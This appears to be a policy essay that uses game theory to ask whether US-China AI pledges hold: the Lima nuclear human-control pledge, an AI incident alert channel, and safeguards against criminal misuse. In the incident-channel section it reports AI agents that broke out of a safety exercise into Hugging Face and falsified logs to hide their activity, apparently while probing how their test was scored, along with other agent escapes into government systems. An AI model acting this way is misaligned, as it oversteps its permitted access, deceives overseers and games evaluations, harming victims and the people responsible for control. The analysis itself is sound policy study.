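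The pledge has no legal force. The two governments published only a matching sentence in two summaries, with no definitions, inspections or end date. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) nevertheless describes a signed agreement. The sentence also affirms only the need for human control, which is a weaker commitment than a promise to maintain it.

The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not most of the work that leads up to it. AI could still search radar and satellite data for signs of an attack (early warning), choose what to hit (targeting), or summarise a crisis for a leader and recommend a response (decision support). A president who ordered a launch because software had misread a satellite image would have kept the pledge. This is a large gap, though there is a case for leaving early warning out of the pledge, since AI might catch some false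 alarms as well as cause others.

The United States had already gone further on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. In Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries, but not China, endorsed a document on military AI that used similar language. Two months later Beijing accepted the narrower Lima sentence. When a reporter asked how China's position had changed, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he could not speak to its decision-making, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

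Later descriptions often make the pledge sound broader than it is. The Los Angeles Times, for example, wrote in 2026 that both sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Command and control also includes sensors, communications and planning tools, and the Lima sentence allows AI in all of them.

### The pledge under Trump

Biden had two months left in office. When a reporter in Lima asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said, "No, obviously not." In April 2025, Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, called the pledge the most significant result of otherwise modest talks and noted that the new administration had not said whether it would continue the talks.

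Trump and Xi came closest to reaffirming the pledge when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.

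This understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it is less firm than the Lima pledge. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, of "major military actions", a much smaller category. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. Requiring human involvement may also be weaker than requiring human control, since a person who only confirms that a message has arrived is involved but not in control. Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the state news agency's version in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts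 to steer China-US relations* (2026). That sentence refers to AI in general and does not mention weapons.

Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. It says that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted in 1985 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

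Neither government is known to have withdrawn the Lima pledge, even after a change of US president. The pledge has no inspectors and no penalty for breaking it, and the people now bound by it have given it little attention, so its survival must depend on what each side would gain by breaking it.

### Why restraint pays on its own

Here restraint means that a person decides whether to launch, and defection means giving that decision to a machine. The table describes the four outcomes from one government's point of view.

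| | The rival keeps human control | The rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| This side keeps human control | C: no software error can launch a missile by itself | S: the rival's software could start a war by mistake, but this side's could not |
| This side automates | T: a slightly faster response, and a new risk of starting a war by mistake | R: either system could start a war, and each might react to the other's errors |

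Suppose that C, the payoff when both sides keep human control, is 12. Each automated arsenal lowers both sides' payoffs by 5, because an accidental nuclear war would hurt both, and raises its owner's payoff by 1 through extra speed. If a government expects the other side to keep human control, it gets 12 by doing the same and T = 12 − 5 + 1 = 8 by automating. If it expects the other side to automate, it gets S = 12 − 5 = 7 by keeping human control and R = 12 − 10 + 1 = 3 by automating. Restraint is better by 4 either way, which makes this a harmony game. If the two automated systems might also set each other off, R would be lower and the case for restraint stronger.

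The result depends on whether a government's own accident risk (5) outweighs what automation gives it (1). The record of early-warning systems suggests that the accident risk is serious. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would not begin with so few and reported the alert as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered it. Modern software might well avoid that mistake, but engineers have no data from real nuclear attacks to test it on, and one failure could be fatal to the state that owns the system.

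### A government that fears losing its leaders

A government has less reason to keep the pledge if it expects an enemy to kill its leaders before they can order retaliation. Soviet planners worried about this in the early 1980s, when new American missiles in Europe and on submarines threatened to cut Moscow's warning time to minutes. The Soviet Union responded by building Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead. It entered service in 1985, and Western writers often call it the Dead Hand.

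Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from retired Soviet officers. By their account, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then check whether they had lost contact with the General Staff and whether sensors had detected the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If both had happened, the crew could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

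Soviet planners also considered a version with no crew and rejected it, according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009). Their government had about as strong a motive to automate as any has ever had, but it still left the last step to people. A few officers following a checklist and relying on sensors for the facts would probably satisfy the Lima sentence's wording on "human control".

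Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed could wait out a doubtful alarm instead of launching at once. If he was right, some automation reduces the risk of accidental war, which counts against the harmony reading. But his argument supports guaranteed retaliation, which Perimeter offered with a crew in place.

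Moscow kept the system secret, and the details became public in the West only in the early 1990s. A secret system can reassure the leaders who have it, but it cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. A government that automated nuclear launch decisions today would have to either reveal the system and openly break the pledge, or hide it and lose the deterrent effect.

We can add the fear of losing leaders to the game by assuming that this danger lowers a side's payoff by 6 if that side keeps human control and by nothing if it automates. The effect depends on whether the danger is always present or arises only when the rival has automated.

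| What each side fears | C | T | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents only | 12 | 8 | 3 | 7 | Harmony game |
| Accidents, and loss of its leaders if the rival automates | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| Accidents, and loss of its leaders whatever the rival does | 6 | 8 | 3 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the stag hunt, only S has changed, falling from 7 to 1. This could happen if a government saw its rival's automated arsenal as a sign that the rival was preparing for a very fast war. The confidence threshold is (3 − 1) / ((3 − 1) + (12 − 8)), or one third. In the bottom row, C falls as well, to less than T.

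The bottom row looks closer to the Soviet case, since Moscow feared American missiles regardless of who or what would launch them. But it overstates the gain from removing the last human. Submarines, mobile missiles, deep bunkers and officers authorized to act if the leadership dies can also secure retaliation, so a government that already has them gains much less than 6 from full automation. Even so, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that faster and stealthier missiles leave a president too little time, and proposed that the United States develop an automated response system based on AI.

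China's forces are the harder case today. For decades China planned to absorb a nuclear strike before retaliating, and kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving part of its force towards launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land. American analysts found about 300 new missile silos in satellite images in 2021, and China has been building early-warning radars and satellites, with Russian help that Putin announced in 2019. A 2013 Chinese military textbook had already described launching on confirmed warning as consistent with China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

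China may have built the silos for another reason. It could leave many of them empty, or move missiles between them, so that an attacker would have to use warheads on all of them. Outsiders cannot tell how far Chinese leaders have committed themselves to launching on warning.

Human control of nuclear weapons could erode without any government deciding to give it up. Launching missiles on warning of an attack would not break the Lima pledge, because a leader would still give the order. But an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, and detecting it, confirming the attack and sending orders use up much of that time. The less time a leader has, the more the decision depends on the software's output. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders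 under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

### A violation that nobody would see

A small software change may be enough to turn a system that recommends a launch into one that orders it. No satellite could see the change, and neither government would let the other inspect its nuclear command system, because the inspectors might learn how to disable it. An intelligence source could reveal the change, but a government considering it would have good reason to think the chance of detection was close to zero.

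If a violation has no chance of being exposed (d = 0), the compliance condition, δd(C−R) ≥ (1−δ)(T−C), fails whenever T exceeds C, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma above, where T is 8 and C is 6. With those payoffs, a chance of exposure of about 7% a year would be enough for a patient government (δ = 0.9) to comply. At δ = 0.6, the required chance rises to 44%, which seems too high to expect for a secret of this kind.

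The value of continued cooperation also adds little reason to keep the pledge. If China automated its arsenal and the United States found out, Washington could threaten to do the same. But in the harmony game, carrying out that threat would cut the US payoff from 7 to 3, so Beijing would have little reason to believe it. The United States could retaliate in another field, such as trade, but the Lima pledge includes no such penalty.

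The pledge therefore depends entirely on how little either side would gain by cheating. A lead in AI may win markets or battles, but handing the launch decision to AI adds little to that lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that requiring a human for major operations had "nothing to do with competition", and he seems to have had something similar in mind.

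### Does such an easy promise achieve anything?

If neither side wants to break a pledge, neither may have needed to make it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the general version of this objection in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states comply with most treaties, even though enforcement is rare, because most of the treaties they sign require little of them. Other scholars had taken this compliance as evidence that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and his colleagues measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger penalties. Compliance with shallow agreements is therefore no evidence that deep ones can do without enforcement.

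By that measure the Lima pledge has almost no depth. The United States already had a broader policy, and China is not known to have had any plan to automate launches. On the day of the pledge, Sullivan conceded that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. Even if both countries keep the pledge for twenty years, that will be very little evidence about whether they would keep a limit on frontier AI, which they would be far more tempted to break.

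In 2014, the United States and China jointly announced emissions targets for both countries. China Focus concedes that the pledge on nuclear weapons is easy to dismiss as "diplomatic choreography", but the climate announcement makes it hard to accept its claim that the pledge went further than anything else the two governments had agreed on a shared problem in fifteen years.

How much a pledge constrains a government can change, though, as it did for Moscow with the nuclear withdrawals of 1991. If China or the United States grew more afraid of a strike on its leaders, it would be tempted to break the Lima pledge. The pledge would then begin to constrain that government, but it includes no means of checking compliance.

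Defenders can reply that even a shallow pledge corrects a misperception. In the stag hunt above, a government that saw less than a one-third chance of the other showing restraint would automate out of fear, and a believable assurance could prevent that. There is little evidence that the Lima pledge did this. Neither government is known to have believed that the other was about to automate, although China's absence from the Seoul document may have raised doubts. Aumann's objection also applies because T is greater than R, so a government that secretly planned to automate would make the same promise.

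The claim that the pledge set a reference point has better support. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made this statement before, so the pledge changed China's declared policy. Officials in either country who oppose automation can now cite a commitment by their own head of state, and foreign diplomats can ask whether a new system is consistent with it. Camp and Bachman recommended using the pledge as the basis for an official dialogue on military AI. The understanding that Bessent described in 2026 extends the same principle to other weapons. That would fit this account, but his reported remarks do not mention the Lima pledge, and Trump and Xi could have reached such an obvious principle without it.

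Sullivan defended the pledge as a first step toward further agreements. In Lima he said that "you need to start somewhere", and that the long-term danger was two nuclear powers being unable to agree on anything in this field. He told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the pledge had been "a breaking of the seal". He said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, so getting them to accept even one limit had some value.

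The order of events only partly supports him. The two governments had already held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, six months before the pledge. Sullivan says that after the pledge he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested. Their attitude changed in the spring of 2026 because, according to the same newspaper, both governments were alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with powerful hacking abilities. That September, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. The Lima pledge may have made those steps easier to propose, but alarm over Mythos seems to have done more to bring them about.

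## Would each side warn the other about a dangerous AI incident?

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised to create a channel for communicating about incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal left out chip export controls. Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted, but agreed within a week.

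The two governments described their agreement in almost the same words. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), they agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's text has "AI" instead of "SI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

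Neither passage commits either government to report anything. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Until the two sides agree on a definition, a government that stays silent can say that nothing reportable happened.

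Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November. He said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides would exchange methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that the channel would ensure that either side can promptly warn the other of a serious incident. That paraphrase describes an ability to warn but no duty to do so. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date.

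It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November, and counted the September talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, as the first round. On 24 November an essay in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the exchange as due that month. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gave no details of them. By early December neither government was known to have published an account of a session on the 27th or announced that the channel was open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, there was no public word on who would staff the channel or what would follow an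 alert.

### Having a line and using it

Setting up the line is a pure coordination game, like the two navies' choice of a radio frequency, because the governments only have to agree on whom to contact and in what format.

Using the line is a different game because the two sides have different roles. The sender gives up secrets, admits fault and may be blamed. The receiver has to decide whether the warning is true.

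An incident in July 2026 shows how the decision whether to warn could arise. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

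Hugging Face is an American company, so no foreign government had to be told. If it had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing before 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Until then, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders covering their tracks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026), which few investigators would have guessed.

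### What the sender gains and loses

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes a test and gets into the network of a Chinese hospital group. The company tells the US government, which must decide whether to tell China's. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on cases such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The table gives illustrative US payoffs, with 0 for no incident.

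| Washington's choice | What Beijing does | US payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Warns | Believes the warning | −4 |
| Warns | Takes the warning for a cover story | −10 |
| Stays silent | Never traces the agent | 0 |
| Stays silent | Traces the agent to the United States | −10 |

The −4 covers the blame for the accident and whatever the warning reveals about the model. The −10 is the harm from a crisis in which China treats the intrusion as a deliberate attack.

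Here the violation is staying silent, so the detection chance, d, is the probability that China identifies the source without being told. If Beijing is certain to believe a warning, Washington loses 4 by warning and an average of 10d by staying silent. Warning is the better choice only if d is at least 40%. If d is 20%, Washington loses an average of 2 by staying silent, so it doesn't warn.

A side that doubts it will be believed has more reason to stay silent. If the chance that Beijing takes the warning for a cover story is one in four, the expected loss from warning is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5, and d has to reach 55% before warning is as good as silence.

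The answer also depends on whether the incident is over. The payoff of 0 assumes that the United States suffers no harm from an agent that China never traces. But an agent that is still spreading could reach American hospitals, or China could guess that the United States was responsible and retaliate. The next table shows the lowest d at which the United States does better by warning China, for different levels of harm to the United States from an incident that China never traces.

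| Chance that Beijing believes the warning | Untraced incident costs 0 | Untraced incident costs 2 | Untraced incident costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 25% | Warning always pays |
| 75% | 55% | 44% | 10% |
| 50% | 70% | 63% | 40% |

A government that needs the other side's help to stop a runaway agent has a reason to warn it, even if nobody would ever trace the agent. The government has much less reason to do so if the intrusion has already ended. The Hugging Face attack was closer to the second case. It had stopped a week before OpenAI identified the likely culprits, although OpenAI still had agents to contain.

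The value of d probably differs between the two countries. In the United States, a victim can publish what happened, and the developer and outside investigators may also publish reports, as they did that summer. Beijing has more control over what Chinese companies and newspapers disclose, so it can more easily hope that an accident in a Chinese laboratory will stay secret. Given these payoffs, Washington has the stronger incentive to warn.

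Both sides could have a stronger incentive to warn each other if hiding an incident meant losing the other's warnings. If Washington also expected to lose Chinese warnings worth 4 when Beijing caught it hiding an incident, its loss from being caught would rise to 14, and the required d would fall from 40% to 29%. But this works only if each side expects to receive warnings. The best-known escapes of 2026 involved American agents, including one that Australia said had breached a government health data portal. If that pattern continues, the United States will send most of the warnings and receive few.

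A government can also delay a warning until it thinks the other side is about to find out. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and Swedish diplomats began asking questions in Moscow. The Soviet government waited until that evening to make a short announcement, although foreign instruments were almost certain to detect the cloud. A high chance of detection therefore does not guarantee a prompt warning, especially when officials hope the problem will go away or do not yet know its extent.

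Five months later the Soviet Union, the United States and China signed a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents if the radiation could affect another country. Neighbouring countries would detect most of these accidents anyway, which makes the promise easier to keep. An AI agent in a foreign network leaves much less evidence, and may erase some of it.

### Would the receiver believe it?

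Even a true warning that an AI experiment had escaped might be doubted, because a spy agency caught inside a hospital network would have reason to make the same claim. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche supported a hotline as a step in the right direction, but thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing has also warned that rivals could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

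Aumann's objection applies here too. If honest and dishonest governments would both call the intrusion an accident, the listener learns nothing from the claim.

A warning is stronger evidence of an accident if it arrives before the victim has found the intruder and explains how to remove it, because an attacker who wants to stay inside the network would lose by sending it. Suppose China thinks an intrusion of this kind is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and that Washington would send an early, detailed warning after 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks. Receiving a warning should then raise China's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to about 92%, and finding the intruder without one should lower it to about 30%.

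A working channel would make silence about an incident look worse, which gives honest governments another reason to report one. But this effect depends on the channel having a record of use. If neither side has ever sent a warning, neither can infer anything from not receiving one.

The sender least wants to hand over the evidence that would convince the receiver. Logs may reveal how capable the model is and which software flaws it exploited. In the example above, Washington's average loss is 5.5 if it sends a warning that Beijing would believe three times out of four. Suppose adding the full logs would make Beijing certain to believe the warning, but would raise Washington's loss when it is believed from 4 to 6. Washington would then lose 6 instead of 5.5, so it would do better to leave the logs out. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, told VOA that the channel's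 durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

A binding duty to report might change these incentives, but Washington seems unlikely to accept one. After the summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a post quoted by Stan that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Two navies that had witnesses

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is the best-known case of rivals keeping a promise to manage accidents. American and Soviet warships followed and harassed each other for much of the 1960s, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships in two days. The agreement required commanders to stay well clear of each other and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies also had to exchange information about collisions and other incidents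 through their naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review complaints.

Both navies kept the agreement mainly because dangerous manoeuvres put their own ships and sailors at risk and gained them little. A captain who cut across another ship's bow could expect the same in return. He also couldn't hide it, because the other crew had watched, usually with cameras and a clear view of his ship's hull number. Because d was close to 1, reporting an incident revealed little and did almost no harm to the side that reported it.

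The record is good, though hard to measure exactly. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), cited US Navy counts that fell from more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s to about 40 potentially dangerous ones in the year to June 1983. The two counts may not use the same definition, and relations had improved for part of that period. During the Middle East war of October 1973, the two fleets had about 150 ships in the eastern Mediterranean without a collision. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when the United States cut many other contacts.

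The agreement had less effect when the political stakes were higher. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. Everyone could see the collisions, but the Soviet government cared more about its claim than about good conduct at sea.

The two navies behaved very differently underwater, where there were no witnesses. In June 1970 the American submarine *Tautog* collided with a Soviet submarine in the North Pacific. The American crew believed the other boat had sunk with everyone aboard, and the US government said nothing to Moscow. The Soviet submarine had in fact survived. The rules in the 1972 agreement hardly applied to submerged submarines.

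An escaped AI agent is more like the submarine *Tautog* than like two destroyers in daylight, because the victim may not notice the intrusion or may not know whose agent it was. The Incidents at Sea Agreement therefore supports having a channel to discuss incidents that both sides already know about, but it is weak evidence that either side would disclose one the other had missed.

### Unanswered calls

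The United States and China have often failed to use their crisis lines. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. After the collision, American diplomats spent hours trying to get senior Chinese officials to take their calls, although the two presidents had shared a hotline since 1998.

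Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The cancelled talks included meetings on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement that shares some aims with the US–Soviet one. Regular military contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended new talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan.

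The Chinese balloon incident of February 2023 is the closest precedent for the disclosure problem. After Washington announced that it was tracking the balloon over the United States, Beijing expressed regret and said that a civilian weather airship had blown off course. American officials called it a spy balloon. Biden later said that it had been blown off course, so Beijing's account may have been partly true. But Beijing gave that account only after the Americans had found the balloon, when it would have had reason to say the same about a spy balloon. The US military shot the balloon down on 4 February, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart that day.

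In most of these cases Beijing had little to gain from a technical conversation. Washington wanted the contact more, so Beijing could protest by refusing it and lose little. Chinese officials have also objected that safety arrangements make it easier for American forces to operate close to China's coast. A government that thinks the fear of accidents restrains its rival may not want to reduce that fear, so a military hotline is less purely a coordination problem than it first appears. This objection is weaker for AI, because a runaway agent can reach either country without a ship or plane going near its coast.

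Washington has used contacts in the same way. It cut back military exchanges after the 2001 collision, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon. But some calls have gone through when they were needed. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that the United States was not about to attack. Li, who had reason to want that assurance, took both calls.

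Official AI talks have also lapsed before. After the Geneva meeting in May 2024, more than two years passed without another, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The two presidents did not agree to restart the talks until May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The new dialogue is also tied to trade. Bessent and He lead both sets of talks, and United Daily News reported that officials were preparing the November session within the trade consultations. When the two men spoke on 6 November, the Chinese side complained about recent American restrictions, and the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) did not mention AI. A breakdown in the trade talks over tariffs or chips could easily halt the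 AI meetings too.

The channel's contact point and message format should therefore enforce themselves, since neither government gains by changing them alone. Regular meetings and answered calls are less secure, because either side can withhold them to protest about something else. A government is likely to warn promptly if it needs help stopping the agent, or if it expects the other side to trace the agent soon and to believe an honest account. When an intrusion is over and hard to trace, a government will usually do better to stay silent, and the September agreement doesn't change that. Better forensic work by the likely victims would help, because it raises d without the other government's consent.

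## Do both sides gain from keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals?

A gang that used AI to shut down hospitals, or a terrorist group that used it to make a pathogen, could strike either country. Chan makes this point in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan), a Brookings interview published before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. After the meeting, Bessent said the two countries would work on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026).

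A pledge to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals could cover safeguards against using models for biological weapons or cybercrime, protection of model weights (a model's trained parameters) against theft, and the exchange of methods for testing models before release. Whether it would hold depends on how much safer a government can make itself by acting alone, and on what it can gain by leaving a model unguarded.

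### When a government would guard its models anyway

Customers can reach a closed model only through its developer's servers, so the developer can see how they use it. The developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate filters on questions and answers, and ban customers. Anthropic banned accounts that had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development," according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

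Suppose that each country starts with a payoff of 10, and that using safeguards lowers its payoff by 2 a year because of staff, computing and customers annoyed by needless refusals. Suppose also that criminals stick to the models they know, so the damage from each country's unguarded models adds up. Each country loses 3 a year if one of them leaves its models unguarded, and 6 if both do. A government that expects the other to guard its models gets C = 8 by doing the same and T = 7 by doing nothing. If it expects the other to do nothing, it gets S = 5 with safeguards and R = 4 without. Guarding is better by 1 either way, so this is a harmony game.

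In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos publicly, and it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software. No agreement with China required this, which fits the idea that the US gains from keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals, though fear of regulation at home may have influenced the decision.

Each country should also gain from protecting its model weights against theft, even if the other doesn't. A thief who copies a closed model can run it without the developer's filters. Developers want to prevent theft because the weights are their main product, but they don't bear the losses of a hospital that someone later attacks with a stolen model. Governments therefore have reason to demand more security than companies would choose. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation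 RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer to get its weights. Sharing defences against these attacks is harder for the two countries than promising to have some, because any defence that China learned from the United States would also help it keep out American spies.

### A dike as high as its lowest part

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different kind of protection in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low, circular island where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the dike along its edge. The sea comes in over the lowest section and floods everybody, so nobody gains by building higher than the lowest neighbour.

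AI safeguards work like this if criminals can easily switch models. Chan uses the term "safety arbitrage" for attackers seeking out the least restrictive model in either country. In this example, the starting payoff is still 10 and the cost is still 2, but one country's unguarded models are enough to supply every attacker, and the attacks lower each country's payoff by 6. The US payoff is listed first.

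| | China guards its models | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| US guards its models | 8, 8 | 2, 4 |
| US does not | 4, 2 | 4, 4 |

If China leaves its models unguarded, Washington loses 2 on safeguards and still suffers the full 6. This is a stag hunt in which each side does better to guard its models if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above 2 / (2 + 4), or one third. Promises should work unusually well here because neither side has a motive to lie about its plans. A side that leaves its own models unguarded suffers the same 6 whether or not the other guards its models (T equals P).

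Cooperation is even easier when one side has a technological lead. Suppose that unguarded American models would do 9 units of harm to each country, and the less capable Chinese models would do 6. If the United States alone guarded its models, attackers would use Chinese ones instead. That would spare the United States 3 units of harm, and the safeguards would cost it the equivalent of 2, so it will guard its models whatever China does. China can count on that, and avoids the remaining 6 units of harm by adding its own safeguards. But if Chinese models improve until their misuse would do 8 units of harm, American safeguards alone would spare the United States only 1, less than they cost, and the two sides would be back in a stag hunt.

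Coordination is also easier with fewer players. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had people choose an effort from 1 to 7 and paid them according to the lowest choice in their group, minus the cost of their own effort. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice soon fell to 1, whereas most pairs who kept the same partner reached 7. Two governments can probably keep dangerous AI from attackers where dozens of developers could not, but only if attackers can't get it elsewhere. Companies that make DNA to order show how hard that is to ensure. A consortium with Chinese members has screened orders for dangerous sequences since 2009, but customers can use other suppliers, and even careful suppliers miss some dangerous orders. When researchers at MIT disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38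 suppliers shipped them.

The United States and the Soviet Union once solved a weakest-link problem together. Travellers could bring smallpox back from any country that still had it, so no country was safe until every country had got rid of it. The Soviet government proposed worldwide eradication in 1958 and donated large amounts of vaccine, and the United States later provided money and the campaign's director. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Both superpowers helped other countries eliminate the disease because it let them stop vaccinating their own people. In the same years, however, the Soviet military was secretly producing smallpox as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later defected. Soviet help with eradication gave Washington no assurance about what else the Soviet state was doing with the virus.

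### Why open-weight models are the hard case

In Hirshleifer's model, a citizen who neglects the dike saves only the cost of building it. A country can gain much more when its companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says openness won Chinese companies trust, brand recognition and users around the world, though it cost them revenue. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that Chinese policymakers value open models because they weaken the effect of American chip controls. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also said open models have "geostrategic value".

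Suppose that each country gets 10 if both withhold the weights of models that could do serious harm. A release by either side helps criminals everywhere and costs each country 4. A second release adds no further harm, because the criminals already have what they need. A country that releases alone gains 5 in users and influence, while the one that withholds loses 2 in business. If both release, each gains 2. The payoffs are then:

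- both withhold: C = 10
- release alone: T = 10 − 4 + 5 = 11
- both release: R = 10 − 4 + 2 = 8
- withhold alone: S = 10 − 4 − 2 = 4

This is a prisoner's dilemma because a country that releases a model keeps all of the gain but bears only half of the harm. If it bore the full harm of 8, T would be 7, and neither side would be tempted to release one.

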